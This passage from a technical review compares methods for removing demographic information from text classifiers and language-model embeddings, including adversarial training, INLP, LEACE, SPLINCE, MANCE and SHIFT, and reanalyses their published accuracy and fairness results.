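| Mention, race | Balanced | 81.2% → 81.5% | 71.5% → 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | Balanced | 77.5% → 75.6% | 60.1% → 58.5% |
| Mention, age | Balanced | 74.7% → 72.5% | 59.4% → 57.3% |

During training, the adversary's accuracy stayed around the 50% expected by chance, which would suggest that the attribute was completely hidden. The new attacker did better in every case, although it had the same design as the adversary. It correctly predicted race for 59.7% of the sentiment tweets not used in training. Many of the tweets that attackers consistently classified correctly contained telling words or phrasing. Elazar and Goldberg found that words in these tweets tended to be rarer, and suggest that they appeared too few times in training for the encoder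 to learn to hide them.

On the sentiment task, accuracy fell by 2.7 points with both kinds of data, but for different reasons. Race doesn't predict sentiment in the balanced data, so the loss there can't come from removing a shortcut. Either the adversary damaged useful features or it made training less effective. The loss also depends on the settings. With three adversaries instead of one, accuracy was 66.5% and leakage was 56.5%.

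Adversarial training lowered accuracy surprisingly little on the skewed data, from 79.5% to 76.8%. Without an adversary, accuracy was 67.4% on balanced data and 79.5% on skewed data, which implies that the test tweets had the same skew as the training tweets, because the shortcut would not have helped otherwise. A classifier that ignored dialect should score about as well on skewed tweets as on balanced ones, so the adversarially trained one had probably kept most of the benefit of the shortcut. An adversary that fully succeeded on such data would have lowered accuracy much more. If 80% of one group's tweets and 20% of the other's are happy, Zhao and Gordon's bound limits a classifier whose predictions are independent of group to 70% accuracy.

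Strengthening the adversary didn't solve the problem. Using five adversaries reduced leakage on the skewed data only from 60.6% to 58.6%, while accuracy fell from 76.8% to 71.5%. With λ at 5, the sentiment classifier never did better than chance.

### Iterative nullspace projection

INLP, the method that Greco and colleagues compared with NLPGuard, avoids this contest by editing the representation after training. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, train a linear classifier to predict the group from the representation *x*. Such a classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*, and its weights form a direction *w*. Scaling *w* to length 1, they replace every representation by

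*x*′ = *x* − (*w*·*x*)*w*.

This removes the part of *x* that lies along *w* and leaves the rest unchanged. If *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and *x* = (2, 1), then *w*·*x* = 2 and *x*′ = (0.8, −0.6). The weighted sum is 0 for *x*′ and for every other edited representation, so the classifier can no longer distinguish the groups.

Another linear classifier may still be able to predict the author's group using a different direction. The method therefore trains a new one on the edited representations, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear classifier is more accurate than always guessing the larger group. For an attribute with two values, each round removes one dimension. The developer then retrains the last layer of the sentiment classifier on the final representations. A nonlinear classifier may still be able to predict the group from them.

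Ravfogel and colleagues encoded the tweets with DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emoji on more than a billion tweets. In each round, they trained the group classifier on tweets of only one sentiment, chosen at random. When group and sentiment are correlated in the data, a classifier trained on all the tweets could guess the group partly from the sentiment, and removing the direction it used would also remove information about sentiment.

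They varied the share of happy tweets written in African American English from 50% to 80%, with the same share of sad tweets in Standard American English. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2022) later repeated the experiment with their code and a test set balanced for sentiment and dialect. Gaps are differences in true-positive rate, in percentage points.

| Skew in training | Accuracy, original experiment | Gap, original experiment | Accuracy, balanced test | Gap, balanced test |
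|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% → 75% | 19 → 16 | 76% → 76% | 14 → 12 |
| 60% | 78% → 74% | 29 → 22 | 75% → 75% | 22 → 19 |
| 70% | 81% → 66% | 38 → 24 | 74% → 74% | 31 → 26 |
| 80% | 84% → 67% | 45 → 15 | 72% → 52% | 40 → 1 |

### Was the original test set balanced?

Ravfogel and colleagues don't say whether their test set was balanced, but it very probably wasn't. In their experiment, accuracy before debiasing rises with the skew, while in the repetition it falls as the skew increases. Relying more heavily on dialect can raise accuracy only if dialect also predicts sentiment in the test data.

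The numbers fit this explanation closely. If the gap is the same for happy and sad tweets, a classifier's accuracy on a test set with skew *p* is

accuracy on balanced tweets + (*p* − 0.5) × gap.

Applying this to the repetition's balanced results predicts 76%, 77%, 80% and 84% on skewed test sets, close to the original experiment's 76%, 78%, 81% and 84%. The original experiment was therefore almost certainly an in-distribution test, while the repetition tested the classifiers under a correlation shift.

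The same formula shows how much of the accuracy INLP lost in the original experiment came from the shortcut. At a skew of 80%, accuracy fell by 17 points. Narrowing the gap from 45 to 15 points accounts for 0.3 × 30 = 9 of them. The other 8 would also be lost on balanced tweets, so they reflect damage to the model's ability to classify sentiment. At a skew of 70%, only about 3 of the 15 lost points came from the shortcut.

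Much of that damage may come from running the method for too long. The script, *run_deepmoji_debiasing.sh*, sets 300 rounds at every skew. Ravfogel and colleagues call their choice of number somewhat arbitrary, and report that at 80% skew the first 180 rounds greatly reduced the gap with little loss of accuracy. In the repetition, the classifier was right only 52% of the time after INLP, so its one-point gap should not count as a success.

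SAL, a method proposed in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, did better while removing fewer directions. It finds the directions along which the representation varies most closely with the group and removes only one or two. With two removed, accuracy at 80% skew stayed at 72% and the gap fell from 40 to 18 points. If the average recognition rate was 72% throughout, the better-served group's rate fell from 92% to 81% while the other group's rose from 52% to 63%, so the gap narrowed partly through levelling down. SAL also recovered none of the four points of accuracy lost by training on skewed rather than balanced data.

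Nonlinear erasure also reduced accuracy only slightly in one test. *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) reduced the gap on these tweets from 30 to 9 points, while accuracy fell from 73.9% to 72.9%. With INLP, accuracy fell to 69.6%.

### Giving less weight to revealing tweets

Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, leave the representation intact and change how much each tweet counts in training. They train a detector to predict the author's group from the main model's representation. Where the detector succeeds easily, the tweet contains strong clues to the group, and the main model should learn less from it. Their debiased focal loss for one tweet is

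−(1 − *d*)^γ × log *m*,

where *m* is the probability that the main model gives to the correct sentiment and *d* the probability that the detector gives to the correct group. With γ = 2, a tweet whose group the detector predicts with 90% confidence has a weight of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for one where it is undecided. The detector's own errors never change the encoder, so there is no gradient to reverse.

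BLIND is designed for data without group labels. Like MABR, it trains a detector to predict whether the main model will be right, and treats an easy prediction as a sign that the main model is using a shortcut.

Orgad and Belinkov fine-tuned BERT and DeBERTa, a later model of the same type, and tested them on a set with equal numbers of tweets from each group within each sentiment. Their comparison included Just Train Twice, which trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. As a control, they ran BLIND with random labels for the detector.

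| Method | BERT accuracy | BERT gap | DeBERTa accuracy | DeBERTa gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.9% | 26.7 | 77.5% | 27.0 |
| Focal loss with group labels | 76.2% | 12.4 | 76.6% | 17.7 |
| BLIND (no group labels) | 76.1% | 24.0 | 78.2% | 24.3 |
| Just Train Twice | 76.7% | 19.4 | 78.0% | 19.1 |
| INLP | 75.6% | 19.6 | 63.3% | 8.6 |
| BLIND with random labels | 77.6% | 48.0 | 78.0% | 25.3 |

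(The 48.0 is probably a misprint, because the control's other bias measures barely differ from those of ordinary training.)

With group labels, the focal loss more than halved BERT's gap but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. BLIND narrowed the gap much less. With DeBERTa, it was 0.7 points more accurate than ordinary training, but the difference is not statistically significant, and a control with random labels produced nearly the same rise. BLIND's gap with DeBERTa was only one point smaller than the control's. Just Train Twice narrowed the gap more than BLIND with both models, although the researchers used group labels to choose among its versions.

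The losses are small partly because Orgad and Belinkov only chose settings that kept at least 95% of the best accuracy, which limits the loss to about four points. Among those settings, they took the most aggressive.

### Giving less weight to dialect words

In *The Authors Matter*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021) first trained one classifier for sentiment and another for race, and estimated which words each relied on. The two sets of words overlapped more when the training data were skewed, which suggests that the sentiment classifier had started to use dialect.

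The Debiased-TC method inserts a "corrector" between the text and the classifier. The corrector gives each word in a tweet a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and multiplies the word's embedding by that weight. An adversary is trained to predict race from the weighted words, while gradient reversal trains the corrector to prevent this. Training should give high weights to words that help predict sentiment and low weights to words that mainly signal dialect.

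In the training data, white authors wrote four happy tweets for every sad one, and black authors wrote four sad tweets for every happy one. Debiased-TC raised sentiment accuracy from 61.4% to 63.6% for a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of words, and from 61.2% to 63.7% for a recurrent network. The convolutional network missed a larger share of happy tweets from one group than the other, and Debiased-TC cut that gap from 41 percentage points to 5.

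This was also a correlation-shift test, as the error rates show. The ordinary convolutional network misclassified 21.3% of happy and 47.0% of sad tweets by white authors, and 62.8% of happy and 23.4% of sad tweets by black authors. These four rates average 38.6%, which matches the reported accuracy of 61.4% only if the four kinds of tweet were equally common.

With those error rates, the ordinary network would be about 71% accurate on tweets with the same skew as the training data. Debiased-TC treats the groups much more alike, so its accuracy would stay close to 64%. It is therefore two points more accurate than the ordinary network on balanced tweets but would be about seven points less accurate on skewed ones.

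Debiasing may not explain the whole gain on balanced tweets. Liu and colleagues also trained Debiased-TC on the validation data, which the ordinary networks used only to decide when to stop training. They report no repeated runs. Adding tweets until the training data were balanced raised the convolutional network's accuracy to 67.6%, but this also gave it more training data.

For gender and age, where the task was again to detect mentions, Debiased-TC lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.3 points for the convolutional network and by 1.7 to 2.6 points for the recurrent one, even though these test sets were also balanced. One likely reason is that the ordinary classifiers had relied less on these attributes, which are harder to infer from a tweet than dialect is, so removing that reliance had less potential to improve accuracy.

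### Balancing and penalties instead of erasure

The simplest alternative is to give more weight to rare combinations of group and label. If 40% of the tweets are happy ones in African American English and 10% are happy ones in Standard English, each happy Standard English tweet counts four times as much as each happy African American English tweet. Dialect then no longer predicts sentiment in the weighted data, and nothing has to be removed from the representation.

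Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, compared eight debiasing methods on the tweets with DeepMoji as the encoder. They varied the share of happy tweets written in African American English from 20% to 80% in training and kept the test set balanced. Accuracy changed with this share under ordinary training and INLP but stayed fairly stable under the other methods, including adversarial training. When the training set was also 90% happy tweets, reweighting and a penalty on differences in loss between groups and classes gave the best accuracy.

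In Liu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, reweighting hardly helped. For their recurrent network, reweighting and ordinary training gave the same accuracy and the same values on all the reported bias measures, to two decimal places. The weights, which they estimated with a separate classifier, probably had no effect in that run, so this result is weak evidence against reweighting.

Han and colleagues also chose each method's settings on a second balanced set of tweets, which a developer may not have. They used the now common version of this dataset, which has 100,000 skewed tweets for training, 8,000 balanced ones for tuning, and another 8,000 balanced ones for testing, according to *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (2022). A developer with only skewed data would tend to choose settings that keep some reliance on dialect.

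A newer approach penalises dependence on the group during training. Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, train a second network to predict the protected attribute and compare its internal representation *Z*ₐ with the main classifier's representation *Z*ᵧ. Their objective is

ordinary loss + β × *W*₁(*p*(*Z*ᵧ, *Z*ₐ), *p*(*Z*ᵧ)*p*(*Z*ₐ)).

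*W*₁ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Here it compares the joint distribution of the two representations with the one they would have if they were independent. The second network can learn from a different dataset, so the texts for the main task don't need group labels.

This penalty, like an adversary trained on all the tweets, is meant to produce overall independence from the group. If it fully succeeded on data with an 80% skew, accuracy would be limited to the same 70% maximum.

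## Erasing gender from embeddings when it is correlated with the task

In the tweet experiments, INLP removed up to 300 directions and damaged the sentiment classifier. For an attribute with two values, removing a single well-chosen direction is enough to prevent any linear predictor from recovering it. Later methods do this to embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model produces for each text, without retraining the language model. But when gender and occupation are correlated in the data, removing the gender direction also removes some information about occupation.

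### Removing one direction

Let *x* be the embedding of a text, with the average over all texts subtracted, and let *z* be 1 for men and 0 for women. The covariance Σ_xz is a list of numbers, one for each dimension of the embedding, that measures how strongly that dimension rises and falls with gender. It points from the average embedding of women's biographies towards the average for men's. A linear erasure method multiplies every embedding by a matrix *P* for which

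*P*Σ_xz = 0.

*P* is a projection, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. The covariance between *Px* and *z* is *P*Σ_xz, which is zero, so men and women have the same average embedding after projection. No weighted sum of the numbers in *Px* correlates with gender, so linear or logistic regression on *Px* can predict gender no better than by giving every text the same prediction.

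Many projections meet this condition. SAL, which did better than INLP on the skewed tweets, uses an orthogonal projection to remove the component along Σ_xz. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses the projection that changes the embeddings least, as measured by the average of ‖*Px* − *x*‖². This projection has an exact formula, so LEACE needs no repeated training. LEACE first whitens the embeddings, so that every dimension has variance 1 and no two dimensions are correlated. It then removes the gender direction with an orthogonal projection and reverses the whitening.

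Neither method takes the task into account. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition, in which *y* is the task label:

*P*Σ_xy = Σ_xy.

Their method, SPLINCE (called SPLICE in the paper's first version), removes the embeddings' covariance with gender and leaves their covariance with the task label unchanged. They prove that one projection meets both conditions with the smallest possible change to the embeddings. This projection exists only if the two covariances point in different directions.

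A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose that after whitening, the gender direction is (1, 0) and the task direction is 30 degrees away, at (0.87, 0.5).

| Method | Embedding (*x*₁, *x*₂) becomes | Gender direction becomes | Task direction becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | (0, *x*₂) | (0, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| SPLINCE | (1.73*x*₂, *x*₂) | (0, 0) | (0.87, 0.5) |

LEACE halves the length of the task direction from 1 to 0.5, which also halves the covariance between embedding and task. SPLINCE preserves both but distorts the embeddings more, with an average squared change of 4, compared with 1 for LEACE.

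How far apart the two directions lie depends on how closely the labels go together. The cosine of the angle is the correlation between the best linear prediction of gender and the best linear prediction of the task label. If those predictions are perfect and each label divides the data in half, it is simply the correlation between the labels:

| Gender agrees with label | Angle | Task covariance left by LEACE | Distortion by SPLINCE, relative to LEACE |
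|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90° | 100% | 1 |
| 70% | 66° | 92% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 37° | 60% | 2.8 |
| 99% | 11° | 20% | 25 |

When gender is moderately correlated with the task, LEACE loses little accuracy, so SPLINCE can improve on it only slightly. When the correlation is very high, SPLINCE has to change the embeddings drastically to preserve their covariance with the task label, a limitation that Holstege and colleagues acknowledge.

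### When the choice of projection matters

In the two-dimensional example, both methods discard *x*₁ and keep *x*₂. The only difference is that SPLINCE's output contains *x*₂ twice, with one copy multiplied by 1.73. A classifier with unrestricted weights can compute exactly the same scores from either output.

Holstege and colleagues prove in general that if two projections remove the same directions and the developer refits the final layer without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the resulting classifiers make the same predictions. Two such projections make the same texts indistinguishable, so an invertible linear map turns the output of one into the output of the other. Every linear classifier on the first version therefore has a counterpart on the second that makes the same predictions. Unregularised training depends only on the predictions, so it leads to the same predictions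 on both versions. SAL, LEACE and SPLINCE all remove the same directions, so after an unregularised refit their accuracy is identical on every test set, however strongly gender and occupation are correlated.

Regularisation penalises large weights, so two classifiers that make the same predictions can receive different penalties. To produce the score *x*₂ after LEACE, a classifier needs a weight of 1. After SPLINCE it can use two dimensions, with weights of 0.43 and 0.25, and the sum of their squares is a quarter as large. In a linear regression on this example with a penalty of strength 1, the effective weight on *x*₂ is 0.25 after LEACE and 0.40 after SPLINCE, compared with 0.50 without a penalty. The two classifiers would still agree here, because shrinking the weight on the only feature doesn't change which texts score above zero. But in an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, shrinking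 the weight on the task feature gives all the other features relatively more influence.

The choice also matters if the developer doesn't refit the final layer, as is usual when editing a language model that must still generate text. Holstege and colleagues tested this on three Llama models, using prompts that mention a profession. They measured how the odds of "he" over "she" as the next word depend on two scores. The stereotype score is high for "plumber" and low for "nurse". The factual score reflects the gender in the word's meaning, so it is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They aimed to remove the influence of the stereotype score and keep that of the factual score.

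| Llama 3 8B | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds multiplied by, per unit of stereotype score | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Odds multiplied by, per unit of factual score | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

A factor of 1 means no influence, so all three methods removed the stereotype and slightly reversed it. SPLINCE kept much more of the factual information than LEACE. But with Llama 2 7B, it raised the factual factor from 15.71 to 24.27, which shows that preserving a covariance does not guarantee unchanged behaviour.

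In a second test, the models had to identify which of two professions a pronoun refers to. Half the prompts followed gender stereotypes and half contradicted them. SPLINCE improved accuracy more than SAL and LEACE did for two of the three models, and the gain was especially large on the prompts that contradicted the stereotypes.

### Strengthening the correlation in training

The most informative experiment on classifiers varies the correlation between occupation and gender in the training data and holds the test data fixed. Holstege and colleagues reduced the biographies dataset from De-Arteaga and colleagues to a yes-or-no task, professor or not, with equal numbers of professors and non-professors. They drew several training sets that differ in how often professors are men and non-professors are women. The test set has no correlation between occupation and gender, so this is a correlation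 shift.

They fine-tuned BERT on each training set, applied SAL, LEACE or SPLINCE to its last-layer embeddings, and refitted a logistic regression on the resulting embeddings. They repeated this three times from different random starting points. In a parallel experiment, repeated five times, they used toxic and harmless comments in English, German and French. They tried to remove information about the language from the embeddings, and varied how often an English comment was toxic.

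As the correlation grew stronger, SPLINCE achieved higher overall and worst-group accuracy than SAL and LEACE in both experiments. This is expected from the angles above, since SAL and LEACE remove more of the task covariance when the labels are closely linked. But the researchers refitted the final layer with regularisation, choosing its strength on validation data. Without regularisation, the three methods would have performed the same. Holstege and colleagues say that they have no theory of when preserving the covariance improves accuracy.

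Fitting the erasure on skewed data causes another problem, which SPLINCE does not avoid. Suppose an embedding contains just two features, *g* and *t*. *g* is 1 for men and −1 for women. *t* is 1 for professors and −1 for everyone else, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Half the people are men and half are professors, but in the training data 90% of the men are professors and only 10% of the women are. *t* therefore averages 0.8 for men and −0.8 for women, although it measures only occupation. Linear erasure has to remove that difference too, so the only feature it leaves is *t* − 0.8*g*, which lowers *t* by 0.8 for every man and raises it by 0.8 for every woman.

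| Classifier | Accuracy on data like the training data | Accuracy on balanced data | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both features | 93% | 72% | 46% |
| Refitted after linear erasure | 62% | 77% | 58% |
| Uses only *t* | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Erasure helps on balanced data, but less than ignoring *g* would. The original classifier does worst on female professors and on men who are not professors. The classifier refitted after erasure does worst on male professors and on women who are not professors, because its correction for gender is right on average in the training data but wrong once the correlation is gone. On data like the training data, the refitted classifier's 62% accuracy is close to the base-rate bound of 60% for predictions independent of gender.

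In this example, the developer can fix the problem by calculating Σ_xz on data reweighted so that gender and occupation are unrelated. Then *t* no longer differs by gender, so erasure removes only *g* and accuracy is 84% everywhere. Ravfogel and colleagues took a similar precaution with INLP by training each round's group classifier on tweets of a single sentiment. The remedy requires task labels, which someone who publishes erased embeddings for general use won't have.

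### What linear erasure leaves behind

Two groups can have equal averages and still be distinguishable. Suppose one dimension of the embedding is −2 or 2, equally often, for men's biographies and always 0 for women's. Both averages are 0, so LEACE doesn't change this dimension. Yet a rule that labels a biography as a man's when the value is more than 1 away from 0, and as a woman's otherwise, is always right.

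Real embeddings contain a good deal of this kind of information. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) measured it in 39 text settings, which combine 13 language models with three attributes. After LEACE, a small neural network could still predict the attribute about 18 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the larger class. Leakage fell when they removed the two directions along which the groups' variances differ most, but gender remained predictable at 14.8 points above that baseline.

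One could add nonlinear features, such as squares and products of the original dimensions, and apply linear erasure to the enlarged set of features. Earlier "kernel" versions of SAL and similar methods effectively do this. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this stops only attackers that are linear in the enlarged set, so an attacker that combines those features nonlinearly can still succeed.

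### Three nonlinear methods

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to make the entire distributions of the two groups match, not only their averages. Their method, LEOPARD, still uses a projection at a right angle, but it searches for the one that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the groups. MMD starts from a similarity score for two embeddings *a* and *b*,

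*k*(*a*, *b*) = exp(−‖*a* − *b*‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls. Then

MMD² = average *k* between two men + average *k* between two women − 2 × average *k* between a man and a woman.

With this similarity score, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the example with −2, 2 and 0, the three averages are 0.50, 1 and 0.14 when σ = 1, so MMD² is about 1.23 even though the means are equal.

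The developer decides how many dimensions the projection keeps. Keeping fewer removes more of the attribute but also more of the other information, and Saillenfest and Lemberger say that no single number is best for all purposes. Training to a small MMD may still leave the groups' averages slightly different, so they also propose a version that first applies a form of LEACE.

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, drops the restriction to projections and trains a series of small networks to rewrite the embeddings. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares two tables of similarities:

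HSIC = trace(*KHLH*) / *n*².

For *n* texts, *K* contains the similarity between each pair of embeddings, *L* contains the similarity between their attributes, and *H* subtracts the averages. The value is high if texts with similar embeddings tend to share the attribute. For a two-valued attribute with a simple similarity score, it is proportional to MMD², so LEOPARD and Obliviator differ more in how they edit embeddings than in what they measure.

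Each round of Obliviator has two steps. In the first, a network learns to minimise

dependence on gender − τ × dependence on occupation,

with further terms that reward dependence on the original embedding and on the embedding from the previous round. Akbari and colleagues include those terms because HSIC adds up many separate patterns into one number. A weak but useful pattern can vanish from the sum if the only check on it is its link to the occupation label. The second step looks for functions of the new embeddings that vary with occupation and are uncorrelated with gender, and uses them as input for the next round. If the task labels are missing, the original embeddings alone have to serve as the guide to what is worth keeping.

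The Obliviator paper reports that its method gave better task performance than earlier methods at every level of erasure. The method also lost less performance with embeddings from more capable language models, which the paper attributes to a cleaner separation between attributes in those embeddings.

MANCE, the most recent of the three, rests on the idea that real texts fill only a small, curved region of the space of possible embeddings. Edits that leave this region are likely to destroy other information. Each of its 60 rounds works as follows:

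1. A small neural network, retrained every eight rounds, predicts gender from the current embeddings. For each text, its gradient shows which change would affect that prediction most.
2. The method finds the nearest neighbours of the embedding among the unedited ones and works out the main directions along which they differ.
3. It keeps only the part of the change that lies along those directions, with more weight on directions in which the neighbours vary more.
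4. It moves the embedding by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.

The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes the two directions with the largest differences in variance, so its rounds work only on what remains. It takes about eight minutes for one setting, compared with a few seconds for LEACE.

### Leakage at a fixed loss of accuracy

To compare these methods, Avitan and colleagues limit how much accuracy a second task may lose and report the lowest leakage within that limit. For gender, the second task is predicting profession from the same biographies. For sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, it is answer preference, and for the safety of an answer, it is helpfulness. The models range from 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and the embeddings come from each model's middle layer.

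In the table, leakage is the number of percentage points by which the attacker's accuracy exceeds that of always guessing the larger class. The brackets give the number of settings with leakage within half a point of zero, out of those where the method stayed within the limit.

| Method | Loss of at most 1 point | At most 3 points | At most 5 points | At most 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (5 of 38) | 18.6 (5 of 39) | 18.6 (5 of 39) | 18.6 (5 of 39) |
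| INLP | 14.1 (7 of 38) | 13.8 (7 of 39) | 13.7 (8 of 39) | 13.6 (8 of 39) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (13 of 39) | 4.0 (13 of 39) | 4.0 (13 of 39) | 2.7 (17 of 39) |
| MANCE | 5.3 (13 of 35) | 2.0 (20 of 39) | 1.8 (24 of 39) | 1.6 (28 of 39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (19 of 33) | 0.0 (32 of 37) | 0.0 (34 of 38) | 0.0 (35 of 39) |

LEACE almost never lowers accuracy by more than a point, and allowing a larger loss doesn't help because LEACE makes only one edit. The nonlinear methods remove far more gender information, but at the tightest limit the average for MANCE++ leaves out six settings where the method damaged the second task too much. Obliviator's figures are uncertain because another table in the same paper shows it within the one-point limit in only 13 settings, not 39.

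Three features of the design probably make the lowest figures look better than they are. The researchers evaluated every round of an iterative method on the test texts and reported the best one, which gives a method with 60 rounds many more chances at a low figure than LEACE. Each test set has 2,400 texts, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about one point, twice the margin that counts as reaching the baseline. The attacker has 128 hidden units and 200 training steps, compared with 512 and 800 for the network that MANCE trains against, so a stronger attacker might recover more information about gender.

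The evidence that the restriction to realistic embeddings causes the improvement is also weaker than it looks, because the comparison changes two things at once. The version without the restriction had leakage of 6 to 10 points, but it also replaced the limit on how far each embedding could move with one fixed multiplier for all of them.

Gender was the hardest of the three attributes to remove, which Avitan and colleagues attribute to its correlation with profession. When profession accuracy could fall by at most one point, MANCE++ reduced gender leakage to the baseline for 3 of the 13 models. With a limit of five points, it did so for 12. Obliviator did not reduce leakage to the baseline for any model at either limit.

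Removing the last traces of gender lowers accuracy so much because occupation itself reveals gender. In the counts of Prost and colleagues, about 91% of nurses are women. An attacker who can tell from an embedding only whether the person is a nurse can answer "woman" for nurses and "man" for everyone else, and will be right 3.9 points more often than by always answering "man". An embedding that truly keeps leakage within half a point of that baseline therefore can't identify nurses reliably. If an embedding passes the leakage test and still identifies nurses reliably, the test attacker has failed to detect some of the gender information.

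Early rounds of erasure can remove cues such as pronouns, which add little information about a person's work once the rest of the biography is known. After that, the remaining cues to gender are increasingly cues to the occupation itself. Average accuracy may not show the damage from removing these, because nurses make up only 4.8% of the biographies. A classifier that misclassified every nurse would lose less than five points, and Avitan and colleagues give no results by profession.

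The experiments comparing MANCE++ with Obliviator varied the correlation directly only with photographs of celebrities, erasing each of 40 attributes in turn. When the second task was to predict the five attributes least correlated with the erased one, MANCE++ stayed within the one-point limit for 39 of the 40. When it was to predict the five most correlated, MANCE++ stayed within the limit for 19 and Obliviator for 2. Each test set had only 300 images, but a difference that large is unlikely to be noise.

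These tests are in-distribution. Avitan and colleagues split each text collection at random, so each gender's mix of professions is the same in the training and test texts. Saillenfest and Lemberger also took their training and test biographies from one collection. In both cases, any drop in occupation accuracy may come partly from losing gender as a shortcut. Saillenfest and Lemberger used a version of the tweets in which each dialect has as many happy tweets as sad ones, so any accuracy lost on that version reflects damage to the sentiment information itself.

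## Switching off gender features inside language models

Suppose every professor in a training set is a man and every nurse is a woman. Reweighting cannot help, because the data contain no female professors or male nurses to give more weight to. Linear projection also fails, because the gender and occupation labels are the same list of zeros and ones, so removing the direction that predicts gender also removes the direction that predicts occupation.

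These data don't show whether the classifier should learn gender or occupation, so that information has to come from outside. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called SHIFT, in which a person supplies it by looking at what the classifier responds to and deciding which parts are irrelevant to the task.

### From activations to readable features

As a language model reads a text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every word or word piece. These numbers are the model's activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because most take part in representing many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

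*x* = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*)*v*ᵢ + *b* + ε(*x*)

Each *v*ᵢ is the fixed direction of one feature, *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how strongly that feature is active, *b* is a constant, and ε(*x*) is the error, the part that the features do not capture. Training penalises the error and the sum of the *f*ᵢ, which keeps most features at zero for any given word.

Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, on about 2 billion tokens of general text. They trained three for each of the model's six layers and one for the word embeddings. The model's activations have 512 dimensions, and each autoencoder has 32,768 features, for a total of more than 600,000 features. The autoencoders could presumably learn separate features for "she" and "nurse" because the two often occur apart in general text, even though the biographies never separate them.

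SHIFT then works as follows:

1. The developer trains a classifier on the biased data. Here it is a logistic regression on the activations of the model's second-to-last layer, averaged over the whole biography. The language model itself stays fixed.
2. For each feature, the developer estimates how much the classifier's loss, −log(probability of the correct label), would change if the feature were zero. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so the researchers used integrated gradients, the technique that NLPGuard applies to words.
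3. Features with an effect above a threshold go on a list.
4. A person inspects each listed feature, looking at the passages that activate it most and the words whose probability changes when it is off. The person then judges whether it is relevant to the task.
5. The developer sets the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
6. Optionally, the developer retrains the final layer on the same biased data.

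The list for professors and nurses had 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 irrelevant. One of the 55 responds to female-related words in women's biographies and makes the model more likely to produce "husband" and "née". The features they kept include one for words such as "RN" and "nurse" and another for passages about science and academia.

### The balanced test

The test set contains equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Gender therefore predicts profession perfectly in the training data but no better than chance in the test data, a severe correlation shift.

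| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy on male professors and female nurses | Accuracy on female professors and male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT, final layer retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

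"Agreement with gender" is the percentage of the same predictions that would be correct if "nurse" meant "woman" and "professor" meant "man", so 50% means the predictions have no relation to gender. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures and do not appear in the paper itself. If *P* is profession accuracy and *G* is agreement with gender, accuracy is *P* + *G* − 50 on people who fit the pattern in the training data and *P* − *G* + 50 on people who don't.

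The classifier retrained after SHIFT is about four points less accurate than the original on people who fit the pattern (male professors and female nurses). A developer who tested it only on held-out people from these two groups would see that loss and might reject the change. But the change raises accuracy by 31 points on the balanced set. The original classifier would be the better choice only where more than about 94% of people fit the pattern.

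Switching off the features produced most of the improvement. Retraining added 4.6 points of overall accuracy and 13 points for the worst group, although it used only the biased data. With most of the gender features gone, the final layer had to fit the labels mainly with features about the work. The retrained classifier matched the one trained on balanced data in overall accuracy but was 2.9 points behind it for the worst group.

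To check the human judgements, Marks and colleagues also automatically selected the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, using gender labels from the balanced set. Switching those off gave the same 88.5% accuracy. (The worst-group accuracy listed for this version, 62.9%, is probably a mistake, because its other two scores imply at least 68%.) Switching off 55 neurons chosen the same way gave only 75.5%. The researchers had planned to judge neurons by hand too, but could not interpret them.

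The experiment covers only two occupations, and their vocabularies differ so much that it is easy to decide which features are about the work. That decision would be harder for surgeons and dentists, or for a feature that responds to "yoga". Pythia-70M is also tiny by current standards. The people who judged the features had built the shortcut themselves, so we don't know how well someone who did not expect it would have judged them.

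### Deleting the words instead

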